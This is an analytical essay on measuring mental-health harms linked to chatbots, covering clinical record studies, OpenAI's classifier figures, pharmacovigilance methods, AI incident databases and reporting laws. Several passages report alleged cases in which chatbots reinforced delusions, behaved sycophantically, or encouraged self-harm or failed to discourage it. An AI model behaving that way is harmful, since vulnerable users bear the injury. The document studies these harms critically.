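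The study can't provide a rate either. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so Østergaard is probably right to call the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". But staff must have missed even more of the harmless use, since a psychiatrist has no reason to record that a patient asked ChatGPT for a recipe. The share of users who come to harm could therefore be far lower than 38 in 126, even if many cases were missed.

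Surveys suggest that the notes miss much of patients' chatbot use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, from surveys of the German and British public and of American chatbot users. If only a tenth of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be 5,400 people, but chatbots were mentioned in the notes of only 126. The number of harmful cases rose over time, but Aarhus University attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes.

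Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee made a limited comparison in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026). They searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI terms and kept 73 patients with a psychotic illness. Three raters sorted them into 28 with "AI psychosis", 17 with neutral use of AI, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. In the AI psychosis group, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other groups. The raters judged that AI had most often amplified an existing problem.

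All 73 patients had psychosis, so the comparison can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of developing it. The excess of first episodes might mean that people early in an illness are more easily influenced, but it might equally mean that doctors take a fuller history from new patients, or that new patients are younger and use chatbots more. Most of the AI psychosis cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits the suspicion that this model was unusually sycophantic, but user numbers and press coverage were growing at the same time.

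To estimate how chatbot use affects the risk of illness, researchers would have to follow users and similar non-users and count new cases in both groups. Existing records can't easily identify the non-users, because a patient whose file doesn't mention ChatGPT may still use it often. South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust in Britain's National Health Service, is using its anonymised records to study which patients use chatbots and whether this appears linked to psychotic symptoms. The study will have the same problem unless the trust's clinicians start asking every patient about chatbot use.

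### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI can search the conversations themselves, so it does not need to rely on doctors' notes. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's chief executive put the number of weekly users at 800 million, which makes 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The two categories are often confused in summaries. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), for example, includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%.

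The percentages come from OpenAI's automatic classifier, not from diagnoses, and because these conditions are rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who were well, it would flag about 800,000 of them a week. That is more than the whole estimate of 560,000 for psychosis and mania, so the actual rate of false alarms must be lower. But even one false alarm per 3,000 users would account for nearly half of the estimate. The classifier will also have missed people who were ill but never wrote anything that revealed it.

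The figures also do not separate distress that users already had from distress that ChatGPT caused. A useful comparison would be the share of similar people who show the same signs in a week without using a chatbot, but nobody has measured it. Converting the weekly figures into yearly ones would require knowing how many of the same people appear in more than one week.

### How many users would die by suicide anyway

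The World Health Organization estimated 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or about nine per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, then

expected deaths = 800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year.

That is about 1,400 deaths a week among people who had recently used ChatGPT. The true background rate could be higher or lower, because users include few young children and are spread unevenly across countries. The rate in the last row below is close to the US rate.

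| Suicides per 100,000 people a year | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 770 |
| 9 | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| 14 | 112,000 | 2,150 |

Even in the lowest row, more than a hundred people a day would die after recently talking to a chatbot that played no part in their death. A list of such deaths, however long, is therefore not evidence of harm or safety by itself. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year, but the change would not be visible in the total because the uncertainty about the background rate is many times larger.

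The calculation also applies to OpenAI's 0.15%, the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Even if every user who died by suicide that week had been in this group, more than 99.8% of the group would have survived the week. The classifier may still identify people who need help, but it is far from predicting who will die.

If an assessor knows only that a person who died had used ChatGPT, a 1% increase in risk means prior odds of 1 to 100 that ChatGPT caused the death. The chat log can change these odds considerably. Suppose it shows that the chatbot talked the user out of telling her family, and that such an exchange is 50 times as common in deaths the chatbot caused as in other deaths (an invented ratio). The odds then rise to 1 to 2. The background rate of 72,000 applies to people who used a chatbot and died. Far fewer would have died anyway after an exchange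 like that one, although nobody knows how many.

### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine, so they can't calculate an expected number of cases. Instead they look at the mix of reports. Disproportionality analysis tests whether one kind of event makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about other products. Suppose a regulator had collected 2,200 reports of adverse events in chatbot users:

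| | Delusions | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | *a* = 40 | *b* = 160 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 100 | *d* = 1,900 | 2,000 |

Delusions make up 20% of the reports about chatbot A and 5% of the reports about the others. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.

Analysts also use the reporting odds ratio, *ad* / *bc*, which here is 4.75 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.1). By one common rule, a PRR of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are three or more cases and a statistical test shows that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Chatbot A would easily meet these criteria, and the regulator would then read the 40 reports.

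The table contains only people who reported something, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that chatbot A's users are four times as likely to become deluded. Suppose a lawsuit over chatbot A prompts 60 more people to report delusions they had in the past. The PRR rises to 7.7, although no new cases have occurred. Suppose instead that chatbot A is badly designed in other ways, and 1,440 users report headaches and eye strain. Delusions fall to 2.4% of its reports and the PRR drops below 1, so the signal disappears even though all 40 cases are still in the database.

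If every chatbot caused delusions equally often, comparing them with one another would give a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of about 1, and the method would miss the problem. Analysts would need reports about other products that people use for hours at a time, such as games, social media and search engines. They would need ordinary complaints as well as dramatic ones. All the reports would have to be coded with the same terms and name the product and model version, and duplicates would have to be removed. No regulator collects such reports about chatbots.

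### Self-controlled case series

When non-users are hard to find, researchers can compare people with themselves. In a self-controlled case series, they study only people who had the event and check whether it happened more often during periods of exposure than during the rest of the time under observation. Vaccine researchers use this method to study rare reactions. Anything that stays constant in a person, such as genes, sex or a difficult childhood, can't distort the result.

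Take 200 people admitted to hospital with psychosis, each observed for a year with two months of heavy chatbot use and ten months of little or none. That makes 400 person-months of heavy use and 2,000 of the other kind. If 60 of the admissions fell in the heavy-use months and 140 in the rest, then

rate ratio = (60 / 400) / (140 / 2,000) = 0.15 / 0.07 ≈ 2.1.

Admission was about twice as likely in months of heavy use. If use made no difference, only about 33 of the 200 admissions would have fallen in those months.

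The method can't control for causes that change over time. A bereavement or a run of sleepless nights could lead to both long conversations and psychosis in the same month. Protopathic bias is a greater problem, since the heavy use may itself be an early symptom of psychosis. Researchers could reduce this error by dating each case from the first symptom instead of the admission, if a relative or the chat log could supply that date. The standard version also assumes that the event does not affect later exposure. Psychosis may well affect it, since families take phones away and some patients talk to the chatbot more than ever. Suicide violates the assumption because it ends all exposure. Statisticians have adapted the method for fatal events, but these versions need stronger assumptions.

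Chatbot developers already hold the exposure data in their dated logs. Researchers would need to link each patient's logs, with the patient's consent, to dated medical records. The logs would have to include months of little or no use and cover any other chatbots the patient used. A patient who uses a chatbot heavily all year has no unexposed time, so researchers would have to define exposure by a change, such as a sharp rise in daily hours or a switch to a different model. They would not need to recruit people who had stayed well or know how many people use chatbots.

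## News reports and AI incident databases

Nobody has yet linked chat logs to medical records in this way. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the European Union and California require the developers of some general-purpose AI models to report certain serious incidents, but do not require the authorities to publish the reports. Most public counts of serious harm therefore start from the news. Journalists find the cases, and AI incident databases, which are public collections of reported harms or near-harms involving AI systems, gather the articles. The entries somewhat resemble a drug regulator's case reports, but the databases have different rules for what counts as a case and how to treat cause.

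### How the databases find and define incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on people who send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit an incident because they happened to read about it. Editors then decide whether the article describes a new event or adds to an existing entry.

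The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. In a near-harm, something outside the system prevented an injury that could readily have followed. For example, a case would qualify if a chatbot recommended an overdose and the user's sister took the tablets away, but usually not if the chatbot's own safeguard ended the conversation. Editors file a risk that has not yet hurt anyone as an "issue", and they usually do the same with a wrong answer that nobody relied on.

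The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, leaves nearly all of this work to software. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards the clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies the individual articles and gives each cluster the most common label. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' content.

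*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (OECD, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as injury to a person's health. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

The two methods produce collections of very different sizes. The AIID had just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) described it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID in spring 2026, and found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. By late November the OECD listed about 19,400 incidents and hazards combined.

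The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to reclassify the AIID's reports under other headings. It collects no reports of its own, so adding its totals to the AIID's would count the same events twice. A fourth collection, the independent repository AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is broader by design because it includes controversies, which need not have injured anyone.

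### Where cause enters the record

In drug safety, an event only has to follow the use of a product to be recorded, and someone judges the cause afterwards. The AIID's editors judge the cause before they create an entry, by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause, and Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" does not mean that anyone has proved a defect or broken the law.

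This test is demanding if taken literally. On a strict reading, Ms A's psychosis and Bowen Wan's death both rated only "possible" on the Naranjo scale, and an assessor who considers a cause only possible can't say that the harm probably would not have happened without it. Editors presumably apply the test to the story as alleged, asking whether the chatbot would have mattered if the family's account is right. That is a workable way to decide what to include, but it excludes, by design, deaths in which the person had used a chatbot and it made no difference. Without those deaths for comparison, nobody can use the database to estimate how often chatbots contribute to a death.

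Each AIID entry also names an alleged developer, an alleged deployer and the parties allegedly harmed, but editors have filled in these fields differently for similar cases. Adam Raine was a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI after he died by suicide. The AI Incident Database (2025) lists OpenAI, GPT-4o and ChatGPT as both developers and deployers in his case. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. His entry lists him as the deployer and also, under a different version of his name, among those harmed. The entry on the death of another user, Austin Gordon, lists OpenAI as the deployer.

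All three were ordinary users of the same product, so the deployer field reflects an editor's choice more than a difference between the events. Gordon's entry also lists nine harmed parties, including "Chatbot users" and "Vulnerable chatbot users", so an analyst counting harmed parties would get nine from one death. Under the guide's current instructions, editors are to put products in a separate field and choose the narrowest accurate description of who was harmed, which should make newer entries more consistent.

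The OECD monitor has a language model write a short justification for each article instead. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) gathers dozens of articles from the last days of December 2025, many of which retell a single Wall Street Journal report. Two Serbian outlets ran the story under almost the same headline, about psychiatrists increasingly linking psychosis to AI use. The model wrote that chatbot use had "directly led to" serious harm for one article, and that chatbots had "directly or indirectly caused" harm for the other. Neither phrase should count as a causality assessment, because the model was given only a retelling of what some psychiatrists had told a newspaper.

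The same entry contains an article about an OpenAI job advertisement and another on how to use ChatGPT's new app features. The model correctly labelled both as background, but they are still attached to an "incident" about suicides and a murder.

### Schemes for harm and severity

Because the AIID does not grade harm, other researchers have added their own schemes to its entries. *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out one of them. The scheme separates tangible harm, such as injury or damage, from intangible harm, and records how close each came to happening. In the AIID version, annotators decide whether tangible harm occurred without considering whether an AI system was involved. This follows the rule in medical coding that the description of an event should not depend on a view about its cause, and chatbot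 registries should do the same.

The MIT tracker uses a language model to rate severity in ten categories of harm and to list possible causes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers. MIT describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. Good agreement would show that a model classifies a news article much as an expert does, but it could not show that the article held enough information for either of them to identify a cause.

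The OECD monitor also has a severity field. In the entry on psychosis and suicides, its value is "AI incident", which indicates that the harm was actual rather than potential but does not grade any injury.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* proposes a standard form for countries to adopt. According to the OECD, the framework's designers reduced 88 candidate criteria to 29. Seven are mandatory, including the severity of the impact and the connection between the AI system and the incident. If people filling in the form must state a causal link, some will guess unless they can also answer "unknown", as the IMDRF device codes allow.

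### Beside a medical case report form

| | Medical case report form | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | One suspected harm in one person | One event or traceable episode, with one or many people harmed | One cluster of news articles |
| Identifiable person | Required | Not required; editors tag a harmed group first | Not required |
| Severity | Fixed tests of seriousness | No grade of its own; CSET and MIT add theirs | A field that a language model fills in |
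| Causality | An assessor's judgment, separate from the event | A condition of entry; developer, deployer and harmed parties are "alleged" | Part of the definition, applied by a language model |
| Duplicates | Companies and regulators search for them | Editors attach new articles to the existing entry | Software groups similar events, but often misses later coverage |
| Follow-up | A medical reviewer asks the reporter for missing details | Editors add later reports and can correct or remove an entry | Software adds articles for four days |
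| Exposure | Dose and dates for one patient | None | None, apart from the volume of AI news |

The difference in follow-up matters most for judging cause. A reviewer can ask for a patient's other medicines if a drug report leaves them out, but when a news article leaves out the user's psychiatric history, the AIID's editors can only wait for another journalist to report it. Whether a journalist does so may have little to do with the strength of the case. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 AIID incidents and found that public responses depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly.

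### What gets in, and how often

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it, and disclose it to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if each filter let through half of the cases that reached it (an invented figure), fewer than 2% of harms would enter the database.

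The filters exclude some harms more than others. If an American teenager dies by suicide and leaves a chat log, and a lawsuit follows, the case is likely to pass every filter. A user's gradual dependence on a companion chatbot may fail the first because nobody, including the user, notices it. The ratio of suicides to cases of dependence in these databases is therefore almost useless for estimating the ratio among users.

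Editors' interests also shape the totals. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. Many are from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and went back through the local press. Another group of 11 covers chatbots and self-harm, violence or other interpersonal risks. At least eight of those 11 events dated from 2025 or earlier, so a graph by date of entry would wrongly show a wave of chatbot harm in mid-2026. At least four concern people who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT about violence or how to conceal it, and one concerns a video rather than a chatbot. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

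The OECD monitor's four-day window can also give one death several entries, because the press may cover it for years. Adam Raine's death has at least two entries and almost certainly three. The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) appeared in August. The OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) followed in November, when OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT was the cause. The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) appeared in April, when Raine's mother was campaigning for legislation.

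In the first title, ChatGPT "allegedly" contributed. In the April entry's justification, its use "directly led to" the suicide, although the summary contains no new finding about cause. The AIID has a single record, dated to the day Raine died, and its editors treat a lawsuit as a later stage of the same event. The copy of the AIID that Mengesha and colleagues used had 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents, so counting reports instead of incidents would overstate the total about fivefold.

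The OECD also publishes incidents as a share of all AI news, and notes that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. The share is an attempt at a denominator, but it measures what journalists write about, so a month of heavy reporting on AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if chatbots were no safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also describes media coverage, tracking how it shifts among 14 themes.

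### What 71 news articles contained

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for English and French articles about a specific person's psychiatric crisis after chatbot use. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 separate cases. All 71 appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Two coders recorded what each article reported about the person, the chatbot, the outcome and the cause.

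| What the articles reported | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 35 of 61 | 57% |
| Admission to a psychiatric hospital | 12 of 61 | 20% |
| Cause described as "alleged" | 33 of 61 | 54% |
| Chatbot "contributed to" the outcome | 14 of 61 | 23% |
| Chatbot "caused" the outcome | 5 of 61 | 8% |
| Evidence mainly from chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 | 56% |
| Evidence mainly from police or medical documents | 1 of 61 | 2% |
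| Time between chatbot use and outcome unknown | 25 of 61 | 41% |
| Psychiatric history unknown or not reported | 38 of 71 | 54% |
| Other explanations acknowledged | 4 of 71 | 6% |

The 61 "cases" in the abstract are articles with complete coding. There were only 36 cases, so a death that ten newspapers covered could count ten times. If the 35 articles about suicide concerned ten deaths and the other 26 each concerned a different person, suicides would make up 10 of 36 cases, or 28%, instead of 57%. The true share could also be higher than 57%, if the hospital admissions were the stories that several outlets repeated. Chung and colleagues gave every case an identifier and published their data, so anyone can redo the count by person.

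The same caution applies to Chung and colleagues' comparison by age. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 reported a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. This may mean that chatbots are more dangerous to teenagers, or that a few teenagers' deaths received heavy coverage. All ten articles about the companion app Character.AI concerned minors, and eight reported a suicide, but two or three widely covered deaths could produce this pattern. Chung and colleagues state that their unit of analysis is the media report and that the percentages are not risks.

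They had expected many articles to use stronger causal language than the evidence justified, but on wording alone, most journalists were more careful. However, "alleged" is a legal precaution, not a degree of probability like "possible" or "probable". Of 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and a journalist will call a claim in a pending lawsuit "alleged" whether the evidence is strong or weak.

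The articles with the strongest causal language were not the ones with the strongest evidence. Only one of the five articles that used the word "caused" relied mainly on chat logs, while two relied on relatives' accounts. The one article based on police or medical documents made no explicit claim about cause.

Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, and journalists have obtained some that no clinician had seen. However, the material often comes from families, who may be suing, and an article can print only a few excerpts. Most articles also leave out much of what an assessor needs to consider other causes. Under the WHO-UMC system, the case in a typical article would be "conditional" if someone could still obtain the medical records, and "unassessable" if not.

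### From a count of incidents to a question

A rising number of incidents can mean that people report harm more readily, that more people use chatbots, or that each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these possibilities by first writing an exact question with four parts, which they call SORT. This is their question about chatbots and self-harm:

| Part | Meaning | In this study |
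|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The period | Each calendar year, 2024 and 2025 |

The risk event here is a bad reply and not an injury, so the resulting "harm" figures do not count adverse events.

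A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then searched the AIID for matching incidents and estimated how many harms each contained. Its average agreement with human raters on whether an incident matched (kappa 0.81) was higher than the raters' agreement with one another (0.68). This was a small check with four raters, and one of them agreed perfectly with the model, possibly because that rater had seen its answers. The researchers also searched the OECD monitor and checked those results by hand.

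| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: estimated number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases left after checking | 1 | 3 |

The total passes 10,000 almost entirely because of two of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025. Six of the 12 concern individual people, three are safety tests of chatbots, and three are composite stories that describe a general pattern. The two large entries are both composites. One is OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other is an assessment of chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote various harms. OpenAI counted distressed users, but the question is about bad replies. Under the AIID's current guide, editors should file aggregate claims of this kind as issues.

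The researchers removed composite stories and duplicates from the OECD's 77 entries, which left three cases with four people harmed. The number of entries had risen almost tenfold in a year, but the number of cases rose from one to three, which is far too few to show a trend. The AIID, although much smaller, listed more individual people.

### Testing the "mitigating" verdict

Since the databases could not supply a usable count, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations in another way:

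1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American. The result rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT.
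3. They added up the months to get the exposure, which is about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of "undesired" replies in OpenAI's own tests of its models. They took this share as 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The result is 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

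Dividing harm by exposure gives

2024: 2.4 million / 4 million = 0.60
2025: 4 million / 12 million = 0.33.

Exposure tripled and harm per conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating" and say it suggests that safeguards are working. They also point out that the number of harmful conversations still rose by about two-thirds.

The calculation is less informative than it looks. If *E* is the number of conversations and *r* is the assumed share of bad replies, then

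harm per exposure = (*E* × *r*) / *E* = *r*.

The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% entered at step 4. The 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how many people used chatbots in each month. OpenAI's 0.15% cancels out, and the calculation doesn't use the incident databases. The verdict therefore repeats OpenAI's published finding that its newer models gave fewer bad replies in its own tests. That finding is plausible, since independent replays and audits have also generally found newer models safer, but the calculation adds no evidence for it.

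The assumption that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT matters less than one might expect. If ChatGPT had 60% of the conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots did not improve at all, harm per conversation would be 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.44, still below 0.60. To cancel the improvement, the other chatbots would have had to give a bad reply in every such conversation. Harm could still have increased in one group while the average fell. Mengesha and colleagues note that teenagers on companion apps may differ from the typical ChatGPT user, and suggest analysing them separately.

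The totals are much less reliable than the trend, because OpenAI measured its percentages on "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, and most conversations in which someone seeks support are presumably easier. If only a tenth were as hard as the test and 2% of the rest went wrong in both years (invented figures), there would be about 0.3 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 0.6 million in 2025, instead of 2.4 million and 4 million. Harm per conversation would still fall, but the 4 million figure would be too high by a factor of more than six.

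Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. These weights are hard to interpret because the simulation varies harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. Overestimating the number of users would inflate both figures and barely change the ratio between them. The real uncertainty lies in OpenAI's percentages, which the researchers had to piece together from partly graphical or relative results, with no data for models before GPT-4o.

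The SORT question is still useful because it showed that the OECD's 77 entries and the AIID's 110,025 harms measured different things, and it made the researchers write down every assumption a critic would need to test.

### The case for the databases

Drug reporting systems have the same weaknesses as AI incident databases. Most suspected drug reactions never reach a regulator, publicity and duplicates distort the count of those that do, and the count can't be used to calculate a rate. Dismissing the AI databases on these grounds alone would be unfair.

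Drug regulators are better at correcting for these faults. Their forms record the patient's age and sex, the product and the dates, so software can find likely duplicates. Regulators also receive huge numbers of reports about minor events such as rashes and headaches, which disproportionality analysis needs as a comparison. Newspapers don't cover such minor complaints from chatbot users, so a proportional reporting ratio calculated from the AIID would compare one kind of newsworthy event with another. The result would depend largely on what editors and journalists had been looking for.

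One advantage of the databases is speed. The AIID created its entry on Adam Raine on the day his parents sued, whereas doctors usually need months to publish a case report. Wei and Heim (2025) argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that audits before release may not prevent every incident and that new kinds of harm can appear unexpectedly afterwards. If so, some early source of reports is necessary, even if it is unreliable.

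Anyone can also read the articles behind an incident database entry and challenge the editors' decision, whereas the full narratives in drug safety files are mostly confidential. Mengesha and colleagues needed this access to reduce 77 entries to three cases.

The databases also cover people whom no clinic would connect with a chatbot. The AIID lists Soelberg's mother as a harmed party, although it was her son who talked to the chatbot. It also includes a case in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a Pittsburgh man's stalking of women. His victims might see a doctor for anxiety or an injury, but they would have no reason to mention his chatbot, so a case report form about them would not name it.

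Mengesha and colleagues also claim that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound on harm, because so much goes unreported. This holds only after someone has removed the composite stories, as their own figure of 10,014 shows. The remaining count is a minimum number of allegations. It would be a minimum number of injuries caused by chatbots only if the allegations were true, which the editors do not check.

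A database entry is most useful to a causality assessor as a lead. It identifies the event, the product and often the model, and links to the sources. The most valuable source is usually a court filing, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over the complete chat log and a family to hand over medical records.

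## What reporting laws and courts ask about cause

Unlike a database entry, a lawsuit can produce a binding decision on whether a chatbot caused a death. Courts apply a much stricter test of causation than reporting laws do. Reporting laws also differ in the causal link they require and the products they cover. The same death can be reportable under one law and outside the scope of another, while the chatbot's role in causing it can be impossible to prove in court.

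### Four thresholds

| Regime | Causal link required | Time limit for a report |
|---|---|---|
| US device reporting rules | The device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury | 30 days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | The incident "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" serious harm | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The incident "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
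| Civil court in California | The defendant's conduct was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the harm | Not applicable |

The American causal test for reporting device events is very easy to meet. Under FDA's rules, an event counts if the device was or may have been a factor, including through poor design or user error. The maker can leave the event out if someone qualified to make a medical judgment would reasonably conclude that the device played no part. If ChatGPT were a device, Ms A's first psychosis, which rated "possible" on the WHO-UMC system, would meet this test, but it might not be severe enough to report. The device rules define a "serious injury" as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A week in hospital therefore doesn't qualify by itself, although it would under the drug rules.

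Under the European device rules, an "incident" can be a malfunction, a use error that the design makes likely, inadequate information from the maker, or an undesirable side effect. If a therapy chatbot worked as designed but reinforced a user's delusion, that could count as an undesirable side effect. The maker must report a serious incident once it considers a causal link to the product reasonably possible.

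The AI Act copies much of this wording but drops "might have led", so it leaves out near misses. It also requires a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, which sounds stricter than a reasonable possibility. If someone has died, however, suspicion of a link is enough to trigger the duty to report. This is sensible because failing to report a death does more harm than filing an unnecessary report.

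In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission said that harm can be indirect when it results from a decision someone bases on the system's output. For example, a doctor might misdiagnose a patient after AI software misreads a scan. Harm from acting on a chatbot's advice, as in the bromide case, is indirect in the same way.

### Which AI Act duties reach a chatbot

These duties would rarely apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the AI Act applies them to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in certain regulated products. For AI that is itself a medical device, the Act leaves injury reporting to the medical device rules. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

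ChatGPT more likely falls under a reporting duty in a different part of the Act. Mengesha and colleagues explain that companies providing general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but businesses that only deploy those models need not. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Under the accompanying code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, serious incidents include serious harm to mental as well as physical health.

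A European user's suicide after long conversations with such a model could therefore be reportable if the provider learned of it and thought a link reasonably likely. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that are serious in the ordinary sense. They also point out that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and nobody has a mandate to combine them. An analyst looking for a signal would have to search both collections.

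### Laws on companion chatbots and frontier models

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT arguably fits that definition. Operators must maintain a protocol for suicidal ideation and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. From July 2027 they must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbot issued and what protocols they use. These reports may not contain personal information about users.

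These reports will count referrals, not injuries. If a chatbot refers one user to a helpline 100 times and that user then dies, the total rises by 100 and the death is not counted. As with incident counts, a rising total will be hard to interpret unless operators also report how many users were referred and how many were active.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). The paper criticizes both states' laws for covering only expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and missing distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. This objection applies even more strongly to psychosis, because a user who believes she has found a hidden code may be elated and never mention wanting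 to die. Britain's Online Safety Act covers some generative AI services, but its narrow definitions have so far excluded general-purpose assistants.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act target developers of the most capable models. Mengesha and colleagues describe the incidents these laws cover as catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Under SB 53, a catastrophic harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident and involve a specified danger, such as help with biological weapons. A thousand suicides by different users would not reach that threshold, because each death would be a separate incident. SB 53 also covers a single death if the developer lost control of the model or someone stole its weights, but a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is not obviously out of its developer's control.

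The table shows how each law would probably treat one user's suicide or psychosis if the company knows of it and suspects a link to its chatbot.

| Law | In force | One suicide | One psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting rules | Now | Yes, if the chatbot is a device | Only if it meets the test of serious injury |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Now | Yes, if the chatbot is a device | Probably, if the chatbot is a device |
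| AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Probably | Probably, if the harm is serious |
| SB 243 | January 2026; reports from July 2027 | No, only crisis referrals | No |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | No, only a duty to detect and refer | No |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | No | No |
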